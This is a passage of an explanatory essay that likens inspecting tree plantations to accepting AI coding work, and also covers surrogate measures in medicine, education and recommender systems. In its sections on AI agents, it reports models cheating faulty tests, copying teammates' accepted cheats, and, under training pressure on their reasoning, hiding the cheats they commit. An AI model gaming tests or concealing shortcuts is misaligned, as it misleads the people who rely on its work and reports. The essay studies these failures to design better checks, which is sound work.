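| Denominator | The inspector reports living trees as a share of planting places, with a minimum for each species, and also as a share of all seedlings used. The client pays on the share of places filled, and examines the site before any more planting if fewer than 60% of all seedlings lived. |
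| Age | The inspector counts in the third and sixth years, and ignores any tree planted in the previous 12 months. |
| Sample | On the day of the inspection, the client draws 40 plots of five places at random from a complete map. The pass mark is 85%, but a site fails only below 78%, to allow for sampling error. |
| Inspector | The client hires someone who has not advised the group, sets the fee aside when the contract is signed, and pays it whatever the result. If no inspector comes within six months of the due date, the group receives its retained money. |
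| What follows failure | The inspector records the likely cause. The client pays to replace losses from storms or fire if similar sites nearby suffered as badly. After neglect, the group replants at its own expense and has one more inspection a year later. |

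## Acceptance tests for work done by AI

A client can inspect software far more thoroughly than a hillside. A programming test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, and a computer can run thousands of tests in minutes. Clients and AI developers therefore often treat a coding task as finished when all its tests pass. But tests check only what their writers thought of, and the people who maintain the software often reject code that passes.

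### Code that passes and code that people would use

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written. Its success rate on those tests was 38%, give or take 19 points.

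METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could be *merged*, meaning adopted into the project's code, without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other problems such as fragile or long-winded code, and one got the central task wrong in a way the tests had not caught. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the average time for a whole task, so the agent's work was still useful.

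Four submissions are very few, and METR's reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves. Later, four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repairs to real software, and 265 of the changes had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To find out how strict they were, the researchers mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had adopted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

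Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the reported problem.

The maintainers were more lenient than METR's staff in one respect, because the researchers told them to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four submissions that passed in the earlier comparison. The repairs were also small. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and one more instruction would fix some of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers might refuse a quite different share today.

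### Tests that turn away good work

A test can also fail code that does everything the client asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

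That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI looked at tasks that models were failing. But the 82 flawed tasks are already 16% of the 500, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the set was flawed.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the description. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. One of these tasks came from a mathematics library whose developer had fixed three problems together. The tests cover all three but the description covers only one, so a model that did exactly what the description asked would fail.

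OpenAI had tried to prevent this. When it assembled the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the company kept the 500 that seemed sound.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. The tests were hidden, but the original repairs were public and had been included in the training data. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the human repair or the exact wording of some tasks. METR had a cruder form of the same problem when its agent found the human solutions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and it had to discard those runs.

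OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time the audit found both tests that were too strict and tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass.

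An overly strict test makes a client pay an agent to redo work that was already right. If a developer uses the same test in training, it rewards the model for guessing what the tester had in mind. An overly lenient test is worse in one way, because no one has a reason to investigate when an agent passes too easily. An agent that fails unfairly may object, and a programmer may then look into it.

### The agent's own account of its work

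A client who can't rely on the tests might ask the agent what it did. Many current models explain their work honestly, and the reasoning a model writes before its answer often reveals a shortcut. But training can make this evidence unreliable, as a training run at Google showed.

Google analysed a run in which the training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

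Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times in some period at the start of the run, and cheating then grew by 26%, as its visible signs did. The cheats the model didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801. An overseer who counted only the cheats the model mentioned would report a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would report a larger one, even though cheating had risen by 26%.

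It was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But the company compared it with a similar run in which the grader did not have access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning made them disappear in the first.

Rewarding an agent's reports to a client puts the same pressure on them as rewarding its reasoning does. An agent that scores better when it reports no faults learns to report none, which it can do either by doing good work or by leaving the faults out. A client should therefore use the agent's report to decide what to check. An admitted fault is worth checking, and the client should never make the agent worse off for admitting it than for hiding it. A report that mentions no faults shouldn't count towards acceptance.

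### Accepted work as a precedent

When many agents share a project, later agents can read what the client accepted earlier. Vaid tested the effect of this by giving teams of agents problems with a faulty test. Each agent could open a file listing its teammates' submitted code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the file and repeated the test on other models.

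| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since other researchers, cited by Vaid, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

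Most agents copied a cheat even when the file labelled it rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat used it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. One is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, which they often cited in their reasoning. The other is that they learn how to cheat from the shared file. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed, and it stays in the file even when it is labeled "rejected". Removing rejected cheats from the file would keep agents from learning the method there, but Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops the cheating from spreading.

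The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of its teammates cheated if the file had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the file had already labelled it accepted. Cheating also carried over to new problems, mainly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

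Vaid inserted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary projects. The results still give a client a reason to be slow to accept work. A planting inspector who passes a bad site has made one mistake, but when an automated check passes a bad change, every later agent may learn from it how to get past the check.

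### Five checks that cover different faults

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so cheating may become less of a worry. But most of the faults that METR's staff found did not involve cheating. The agent had left out documentation and tests that the project needed but the hidden tests did not measure, which an honest agent can also do.

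A client can start with a set of tests that the agent never sees. Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code that recognises them, as some models did in ImpossibleBench. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes these tests. The client should keep them off the public web and try them out before the job begins. Someone who has not seen the tests can write a correct solution, which should pass, and someone else can add deliberate faults to a copy, which should fail. This catches many of the problems that OpenAI found, but it means doing part of the job twice. When the agent fails, the client can say which requirement it missed without revealing the input. Each verdict still reveals something about the tests, so the client will need new ones after several rounds. Hidden tests also miss anything that a program can't check, such as whether an explanation makes sense.

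People have to judge those qualities, and since they can't read everything, they should read a random sample. The client should draw it after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care over the changes that someone will read. Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many changes. Reviewers are also inconsistent, as the maintainers showed when they refused 32% of work that their projects had already adopted. A client can measure this inconsistency by including some old changes that have served well for years, without telling the reviewers. A modest sample will probably miss rare faults. If one change in a hundred contains a serious error, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none (0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times). The client should therefore inspect every change in which a single error could do great harm.

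The reviewer should have had no part in the work and have nothing to gain from its acceptance. The Philippine extension officers had advised the groups whose trees they counted, and a programmer who spent a month instructing an agent is in much the same position. An outsider takes longer to understand the code and may not know why an odd-looking line is there. It helps if the outsider reads the change before the agent's explanation.

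Another AI model can review every change cheaply. Vaid's reviewer caught almost every cheat even though it was the same model as the cheating agents, but the cheats were of an obvious kind. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had AI agents and human engineers look for broken tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. If the engineers were right, AI reviewers are weakest at noticing that a check lets bad work through. It therefore makes sense to have a model read everything and people read the sample, including some changes that the model approved.

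Anything that must not get worse needs its own score. If a client averages 95 for new features with 40 for security, the result is 67.5, so a pass mark of 65 would let a dangerous change through. Each score should instead have its own minimum, which high scores elsewhere cannot offset. SWE-bench Verified does something like this by rerunning tests that passed before the repair and failing any change that breaks one of them. The maintainers still found that some passing changes broke other code, because the old tests did not cover everything. Separate scores have the same weakness, since they protect only what somebody thought to list. The client must also measure speed, security and the rest before work on the old system begins.

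Finally, the client should keep a record of accepted work that later turns out to be bad. Each entry gives the change, the fault, the date, and the check that should have caught it. If 12 of 300 accepted changes prove faulty within three months, the acceptance test let through at least 4% bad work, and the client can see from the entries where to tighten it. Somebody has to trace each fault back to the change that caused it, which can take longer than the repair. The record leaves out good work that the client rejected, so a second reviewer should recheck a few rejections. Code that works but gets harder to change every year is also slow to appear in it. Where agents read the project's history, the client should mark the reversal there too, since that reduced copying in Vaid's experiment.

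In the invented billing example, the agent finishes its 36 modules in 900 changes, all of which pass the tests it could see. The company has held back 20,000 old invoices, including refunds and part-months, and runs them through the new system. A programmer investigates every difference, because the old system made mistakes that the new one shouldn't have to copy. The company then draws 60 of the 900 changes at random. The two programmers it named at the start, who have not worked with the agent, accept 45 of them. By the formula used for trees, with each change drawn separately, the estimate is 75%, give or take 11 points, so between about 580 and 770 of the 900 changes are probably fit to keep. Even the top of that range is below the 90% pass mark the company had set. Ten of the 15 rejected changes contain their own copy of the same tax rule, so a programmer would have to find and edit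 every copy whenever the tax changed. The tests did not detect the copies because every invoice came out right. The agent moves the rule to one place for the whole system, and the company draws a new sample of 60, since the agent now knows what was wrong with the old one. Invoice delivery times and data security have their own minimum scores, and the company will not release the system if either gets worse, however many changes the programmers accept.

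## Choosing an early measure for a result that comes years later

The client uses an acceptance test to decide whether to accept the work, but must also set next year's budget, choose which crews to rehire and decide whether to copy a new planting method elsewhere. These decisions can't wait ten years for a hillside to become a forest, so the client needs an *early measure*, a proxy taken soon after the work to predict the late outcome. Statisticians call it a *surrogate*. First-year survival is the obvious candidate for trees, although average losses at the Asian sites in Banin and colleagues' study rose from 18% after one year to 44% after five to ten years.

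AI developers depend on early measures even more than tree planters do, because training often adjusts a system within hours. Unless developers can simulate the later consequences, they have to base the reward on something they can observe in that time.

### When an early measure is valid

The usual way to choose an early measure is to look for something that correlates with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter rule for medical trials, where researchers may compare treatments by tumour response because deaths take years to accumulate. Under this rule, a researcher who tests whether the treatments differ on the surrogate must also be validly testing whether they differ on the true outcome. In symbols, the main requirement is

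λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

where λ is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t, S is the history of the early measure up to that time, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's S, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction. S must also carry some information about the outcome, or a coin toss would qualify.

For trees, the criterion means that sites with 80% survival after one year should have the same average canopy in year 10, however the crews planted and tended them. If sites planted by one method later have less canopy than other sites with the same first-year survival, that method affects the forest in a way the survival count doesn't measure.

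A measure can therefore be valid for one comparison and useless for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease in comparisons of drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might be a good way to judge an anti-smoking course, but they could not be used to judge a pill meant to prevent lung cancer. Likewise, a forester who has shown that first-year survival predicts canopy across species mixes would still need to test whether it does so across watering schedules.

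The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a plausible early measure that failed. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment was working by the early measure before the comparison began. Researchers then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide.

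After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but raised the risk of death from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent, to 3.6 times the risk on placebo.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied this result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial never covered. Evidence that an early measure failed, like evidence that it worked, is specific to the treatment and patients studied.

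### Predicting the late outcome from several early ones

Prentice's rule is about whether treatments differ at all. A client usually also wants to know by how much. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They use two sets of data. One comes from older cases in which the late outcome is already known, and the other from a new programme that has only early results so far. From the older cases they estimate

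h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average late outcome Y among cases with early results s and starting characteristics x. This is the *surrogate index*. If the new programme was assigned at random, the predicted effect is

average of h(S, X) in the treated group − average of h(S, X) in the untreated group.

In the simplest version, each early measure has a fixed weight. Suppose researchers want to predict how smaller classes affect graduation rates. In the older data, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading by 3, the predicted gain is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points.

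This prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- The treated and untreated groups in the new programme do not differ in some hidden way that affects the results. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Once the early measures and starting characteristics are known, the treatment carries no further information about the late outcome. Athey and colleagues call this *surrogacy*, and it is Prentice's criterion.
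- The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the old cases and the new ones. They call this *comparability*. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, gives the example of someone who measures the early effects of job training in Guatemala but learns from Mexican records how early employment relates to later employment.

Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the final result only through the early measure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both the early measure and the final result is enough. Deep soil, for example, helps seedlings survive their first year and helps the survivors grow, so part of the correlation between survival and canopy on old sites comes from the soil. A crew that raises survival by planting more carefully doesn't deepen the soil, so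 its sites will gain less canopy than the correlation suggests.

Athey and colleagues tried the index on nine years of data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. The programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set that result aside and tried to predict it from the early Riverside data. They used records of 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to the nine-year average employment rate.

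| Quarters of Riverside data used | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early gain that later shrank. After six quarters, anyone who assumed that the gain would last would have overestimated the programme's effect by more than 80%. The index's estimate was within half a point of the actual effect.

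The index may not be this accurate everywhere. It was much too low after one quarter, and nobody could have known at the time that six would be enough. The comparability assumption also failed the researchers' own test. Given the same six quarters of history, people in Riverside went on to work about one percentage point less than people in the other counties. The prediction may still have been accurate because a shortfall that affects participants and controls equally cancels out when the two groups are compared. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

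The three other counties ran their programmes at about the same time as Riverside, so their nine-year records were not available when Riverside had six quarters of data. The index would have helped only a later programme, so Athey and colleagues propose that new programmes use a shared library of indices that have matched long-term results in completed ones.

### Watering until the inspector leaves

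Goodhart's law also applies to early measures, which can stop predicting the later result once people are judged by them. In an invented example, a forestry department has records from many old sites, where canopy cover in year 10 equals 0.7 times the survival rate in year 1. A typical site has 60% survival in year 1 and 42% canopy cover in year 10. The department starts judging its offices by year-1 survival, so one office waters its seedlings until the inspection, then stops. The extra seedlings that survived because of the watering have shallow roots and die in the next dry season.

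| | Ordinary site | Watered site |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at year 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Canopy in year 10, predicted from year 1 | 42% | 63% |
| Alive at year 2 | 54% | 54% |
| Actual canopy in year 10 | 42% | 42% |

The index predicts a canopy gain of 21 percentage points, but there is no gain. The old records and the inspector's count were both accurate, but the relationship between survival and canopy no longer held because watering raised survival in a way that had not occurred at the old sites. Prentice's criterion fails here, since an unwatered site with 90% survival would have reached 63% canopy and the watered one reaches only 42%.

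The error can also lead the department to spread the wrong method. If a second office raises year-1 survival to 70% by choosing species that suit the soil, and the old relationship still holds for its trees, it will end up with 49% canopy. The department's index ranks this office below the one that watered, so the department would spread watering instead.

The office that watered may have acted in good faith, and on some sites watering through the first dry season does help trees establish themselves. The department couldn't tell from the year-1 count whether it had done so here, but it could have found out by counting again a year later. On the old sites, nine in ten of the trees alive at year 1 were still alive at year 2, so the watered site should have had 81% alive at year 2. A count of 54% would have exposed the problem eight years before the canopy did.

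### Practice scores and learning with a chatbot

Schools use practice problems as an early measure of learning, because a student who solves them unaided will probably solve similar ones in an exam. A chatbot can raise practice scores without improving learning, much as watering raised first-year survival. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025).

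They assigned about 50 classes to one of three conditions. Some students practised maths with only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third group had the same chatbot with safeguards. It was given correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and was instructed to give hints rather than answers. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without any help. These figures are calculated from the control group's average scores and the estimated effects in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

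| Help during practice | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The version with safeguards more than doubled practice scores and removed almost all of the harm to exam scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than the control group. A school that chose by practice scores would have ranked the plain chatbot above no chatbot. Asking the students would not have helped much, because those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

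Students took the exam right after practice, in the same 90-minute session, so the experiment shows that assisted practice was a poor guide to unaided ability, but it didn't measure what students remembered months later. GPT-4 is an old model that answered these practice problems correctly only about half the time. Current models would do far better, but that probably wouldn't remove the harm, since Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was students asking for solutions rather than the chatbot's mistakes.

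Studies from 2026 give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could use a GPT-5 assistant on 11 fraction problems and then had to solve three without it, while 318 others worked alone throughout. The people who had the assistant were less persistent and did worse on their own. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years, although it relied on natural differences between problems instead of an experiment.

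Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite on average. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. About half were allowed to use AI and were given a GPT-4o account. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later its lead was 3.9 points, though the statistical evidence for that lead is weaker (p = 0.068). Across 14 other studies, the average effect of AI on learning was also positive. *StudentBench* (2026), in which AI systems planned lessons and taught students for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, found gains equivalent to those from human tutors.

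How students use the tool may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them produced essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were rated slightly below the control group's. Very few students used AI this way, and those who did had chosen to, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Contractor and Reyes also list six experiments that randomly steered students towards one way of using the same tool. In four of them, steering students away from ready answers raised their later scores.

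These results support the claim that work done with an AI assistant is weak evidence of what a person can do without it, but not the general claim that AI harms learning. A company that wants its programmers to understand their own software should test that understanding directly, since fast work with an AI tool could come from either the programmers' skill or the tool.

### Early signals in recommender systems

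Online platforms have more experience with early measures than almost anyone, because they can run thousands of experiments a year. A *recommender system* is a program that chooses which podcast, film or post to show each user. It can learn within hours what people click on, but the company usually cares more about whether they still use the service several months later.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for podcasts, measuring long-term engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. A *bandit* algorithm tries several options and gradually favours those with better results. If it had to wait for the full measurement, it would learn nothing about a new show for the first 60 days.

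A system can shorten the wait by learning from shows whose 60 days are already over. Suppose listeners return to a typical show on 10 of the 60 days, but those who come back in the first week return on 18. If most of a new show's first listeners come back within a week, the system predicts a figure close to 18 and starts recommending the show more often. It revises the prediction daily as new data arrive. On day 60, it replaces the prediction with the true figure, checks the early signal against it, and adds the show to the completed cases it uses to assess later ones.

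*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index built from early data with the revenue that customers had actually produced after 18 months. Once the index had more than a month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. The choice of early measure mattered, because a policy that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

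*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reviewed 200 experiments at Netflix and found that the index agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time. That figure is less impressive because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes the index would have approved for launch, 79% also passed at two months. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes that passed at two months.

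Reversals, where early and late effects point in opposite directions, seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. They also suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. But reversals do occur, especially when a platform changes the quality of what it shows. Facebook once removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

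The experts also described a more deliberate failure. A team might notice that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. As in the watering example, the early measure goes up, but the notification doesn't make the service more useful. A recommender system that optimises an early signal could find such a trick without anyone intending it.

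Platforms can discover and replace a bad measure several times in the life of one plantation, because their "long term" is often two months. Even so, the workshop concluded that nobody can validate an early measure without running at least some experiments to the end.

### Building an early measure and keeping it up to date

A client should start with completed cases and must include the failures. If a forestry department keeps ten-year records only for sites that still have trees, first-year survival will look like a better predictor than it is. The most useful cases are experiments that changed the early result, because they show what happens to the later result when people deliberately change the early one. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which predictions from ordinary records sometimes had the wrong sign.

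Several measures are usually safer than one, and they should be hard to raise by the same trick. Athey and colleagues describe an online shop that predicts purchases from clicks on its advertisements. Clickbait would raise clicks but not purchases. Because visitors would leave quickly, adding the time they spend on the site would reduce the prediction error. For trees, a client might combine survival, height growth and root condition.

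However, experts at the workshop found it hard to beat the simplest measure, an early reading of the outcome itself, and distrusted complicated indices that nobody could explain. A department with 12 completed sites also can't estimate reliable weights for ten measures, so two or three that a field officer understands will probably work better.

Before tying money or a training reward to the measure, the client should ask someone to find the easiest way to raise it without improving the outcome. A forester would soon think of watering the trees only until inspection day. For software, the client can have another AI model look for such tricks on a copy of the program. Each trick that works is a reason to change the measure or its date, for example by counting trees a full year after the last watering.

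The client also needs to re-estimate the relationship between the early score and the final outcome whenever the method changes. A new tree species or a new version of an AI model may produce the same early score but a different final outcome. That outcome will take years, but the client can compare predictions with intermediate results, as the department could have done with its year-2 count. Until then, it makes sense to try the new method on a few sites and keep the old one on the rest.

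In the invented billing example, the company won't know until month 36 whether changes to the new system take 30% fewer hours. At month 3, it times four developers who are new to the code as they make 12 set changes, such as adding a discount. The changes come from real requests in past years, and the agent that moved the system has not seen the list. The developers may use their usual coding assistant but not that agent, because the company may no longer have it in three years. Before the move, other newcomers averaged 10 hours per change on the same list. These four average 6.5 hours, a saving of 35%. In six earlier rewrites, all by human programmers, the saving at month 36 averaged 0.8 times the saving at month 3, so the company predicts a final saving of 28%, just short of its goal. Because twelve timings and six human rewrites are weak evidence about code written by an AI agent, the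 company also counts the faults that the 12 changes introduce and plans to repeat the exercise at month 12 with new developers and a new list.

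## Measuring the late result against what would have happened anyway

In the tenth year, a client can measure the canopy instead of predicting it, but the measurement doesn't show how much of the canopy the planting produced. Villagers may have sold their goats, the rains may have been good, or the government may have banned logging, as the Philippine government did just before it launched its planting programme. Trees would then have spread on unplanted land too. To isolate the effect of the planting, the client needs a *comparison case*, a similar place left unplanted, which shows what would have happened anyway.

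The simplest calculation needs four measurements:

effect = (planted land at the end − planted land at the start) − (unplanted land at the end − unplanted land at the start)

If canopy rises from 20% to 38% on planted hillsides and from 20% to 33% on similar unplanted ones, planting added 5 percentage points, not 18. Economists call this comparison *difference in differences*. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had planted anything, which is often doubtful because foresters choose where to plant. If they pick the most eroded slopes, the planted land may gain less canopy than the unplanted land, however well they plant.

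### Before and after planting at 430 sites in Kangra

Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, made this kind of comparison in Kangra, a district of Himachal Pradesh in northern India. They had reason to expect good results there. The state is well run by Indian standards, villagers and foresters have long managed forests together, and a ban on felling green trees has stopped commercial logging since 1986. The forest department fences each new plantation for five years.

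The researchers randomly picked 60 of the 181 *panchayats* (elected village governments) in four forest ranges. They had no list of plantations, so they asked residents to help find them, and mapped the boundaries of 430. The paper gives founding dates from 1965 to 2018, although its sampling rule called for plantations made after 1980. Clear enough satellite images were available for 1991, 1993, 1996, 1998, 2009 and 2018. For each plantation at each of these dates, they estimated the share of land under dense canopy, where tree crowns cover more than 40% of the ground. They also estimated the share under broadleaf trees, which local people value more than conifers for firewood and animal fodder.

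Foresters had planted these sites in different years, which made possible an *event study*, in which researchers line up records by the number of years before or after an event instead of by calendar year. A site planted in 2003 is at year −5 in the 1998 image, year 6 in the 2009 image and year 15 in the 2018 image. Sites not yet planted show how such land was changing beforehand. If planting works, canopy should grow faster after year zero than before. Coleman and colleagues compared sites within the same panchayat and year, so that a panchayat-wide drought would not look like an effect of planting. They also allowed for slope, elevation, size and distance from a road.

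Dense canopy did not grow faster after planting. Its trend was slightly negative, very close to zero, and statistically indistinguishable from the trend before planting. Plantations more than 20 years old had about as much dense canopy as newly planted land, although the researchers expected growth to be visible from space within five to nine years. They also considered whether planting had slowed a decline, but found no strong decline before planting.

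Broadleaf cover was about 10% lower on 20-year-old plantations than on new ones. The researchers estimated this by fitting one straight line to the years before planting and another to the years after. When they estimated each age separately, the loss became statistically clear only at around 20 years.

The researchers also interviewed 2,400 households, 40 in each panchayat. About 42% used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those users rated their dependence on plantations as medium or high. Most plantations had fewer than ten users in the sample for any one purpose.

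Coleman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results. Farms and pastures occupy most of the open land, so foresters usually plant where trees already grow and there is little room for more canopy. Foresters also have planting targets, and may choose species that villagers don't want, because those species are more likely to survive neglect.

The study could have missed some gains. It would record no change on a hillside that went from 5% to 35% canopy, which is still below the 40% line, or in a dense stand that grew denser. Nobody measured carbon, so the conclusion that planting did little for the climate is inferred from canopy. The earliest images are the least reliable, and eleven years passed between the fourth and fifth images. The researchers could adjust for slope and roads but not for everything foresters consider when they choose a site. They interviewed each household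 only once, so they could learn who used the plantations but not whether the plantations had made those people better off.

### Plantations that did better

Rana, Fischer and colleagues (2024) found a much more favorable result for many of the same plantations. In *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support*, they report that forest cover rose between 2001 and 2017 on 279 of 377 plantations, or 74%. On 24.4% of them, cover rose and local people also made heavy use of the plantation.

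Part of the difference comes from the definition of forest. Rana and colleagues used national maps that count land as forest once tree crowns cover 10% of it, so the maps could register sparse growth that the Kangra event study did not count. They also measured the change on each site without subtracting the change on unplanted land. That may be good enough for their aim, which was to find out which conditions go with good results. But 74% is probably too high as a measure of what planting achieved, because forest cover was rising in India generally during part of that period.

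An average of zero can also include some successes. Fischer, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Forest restoration for environment and well-being is associated with empowered local governance*, returned to the 430 plantations to see whether local control made a difference. They interviewed people who knew each plantation's history, such as forest guards and members of forest committees. Local people had influenced the choice of site or species at 333 plantations, but they had also kept control until 2018 at only 113 of these, for example by setting grazing rules, punishing people who broke them, or putting out fires.

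The annual change in dense canopy was 0.249 percentage points higher on the 113 plantations under lasting local control than on the others, a difference of about 10 points over 40 years. The others were losing about 0.07 points a year, a decline too small to distinguish from no change, so the 113 gained roughly 0.18 points a year, or 7 points over 40 years. Households also benefited more from these plantations than from the others.

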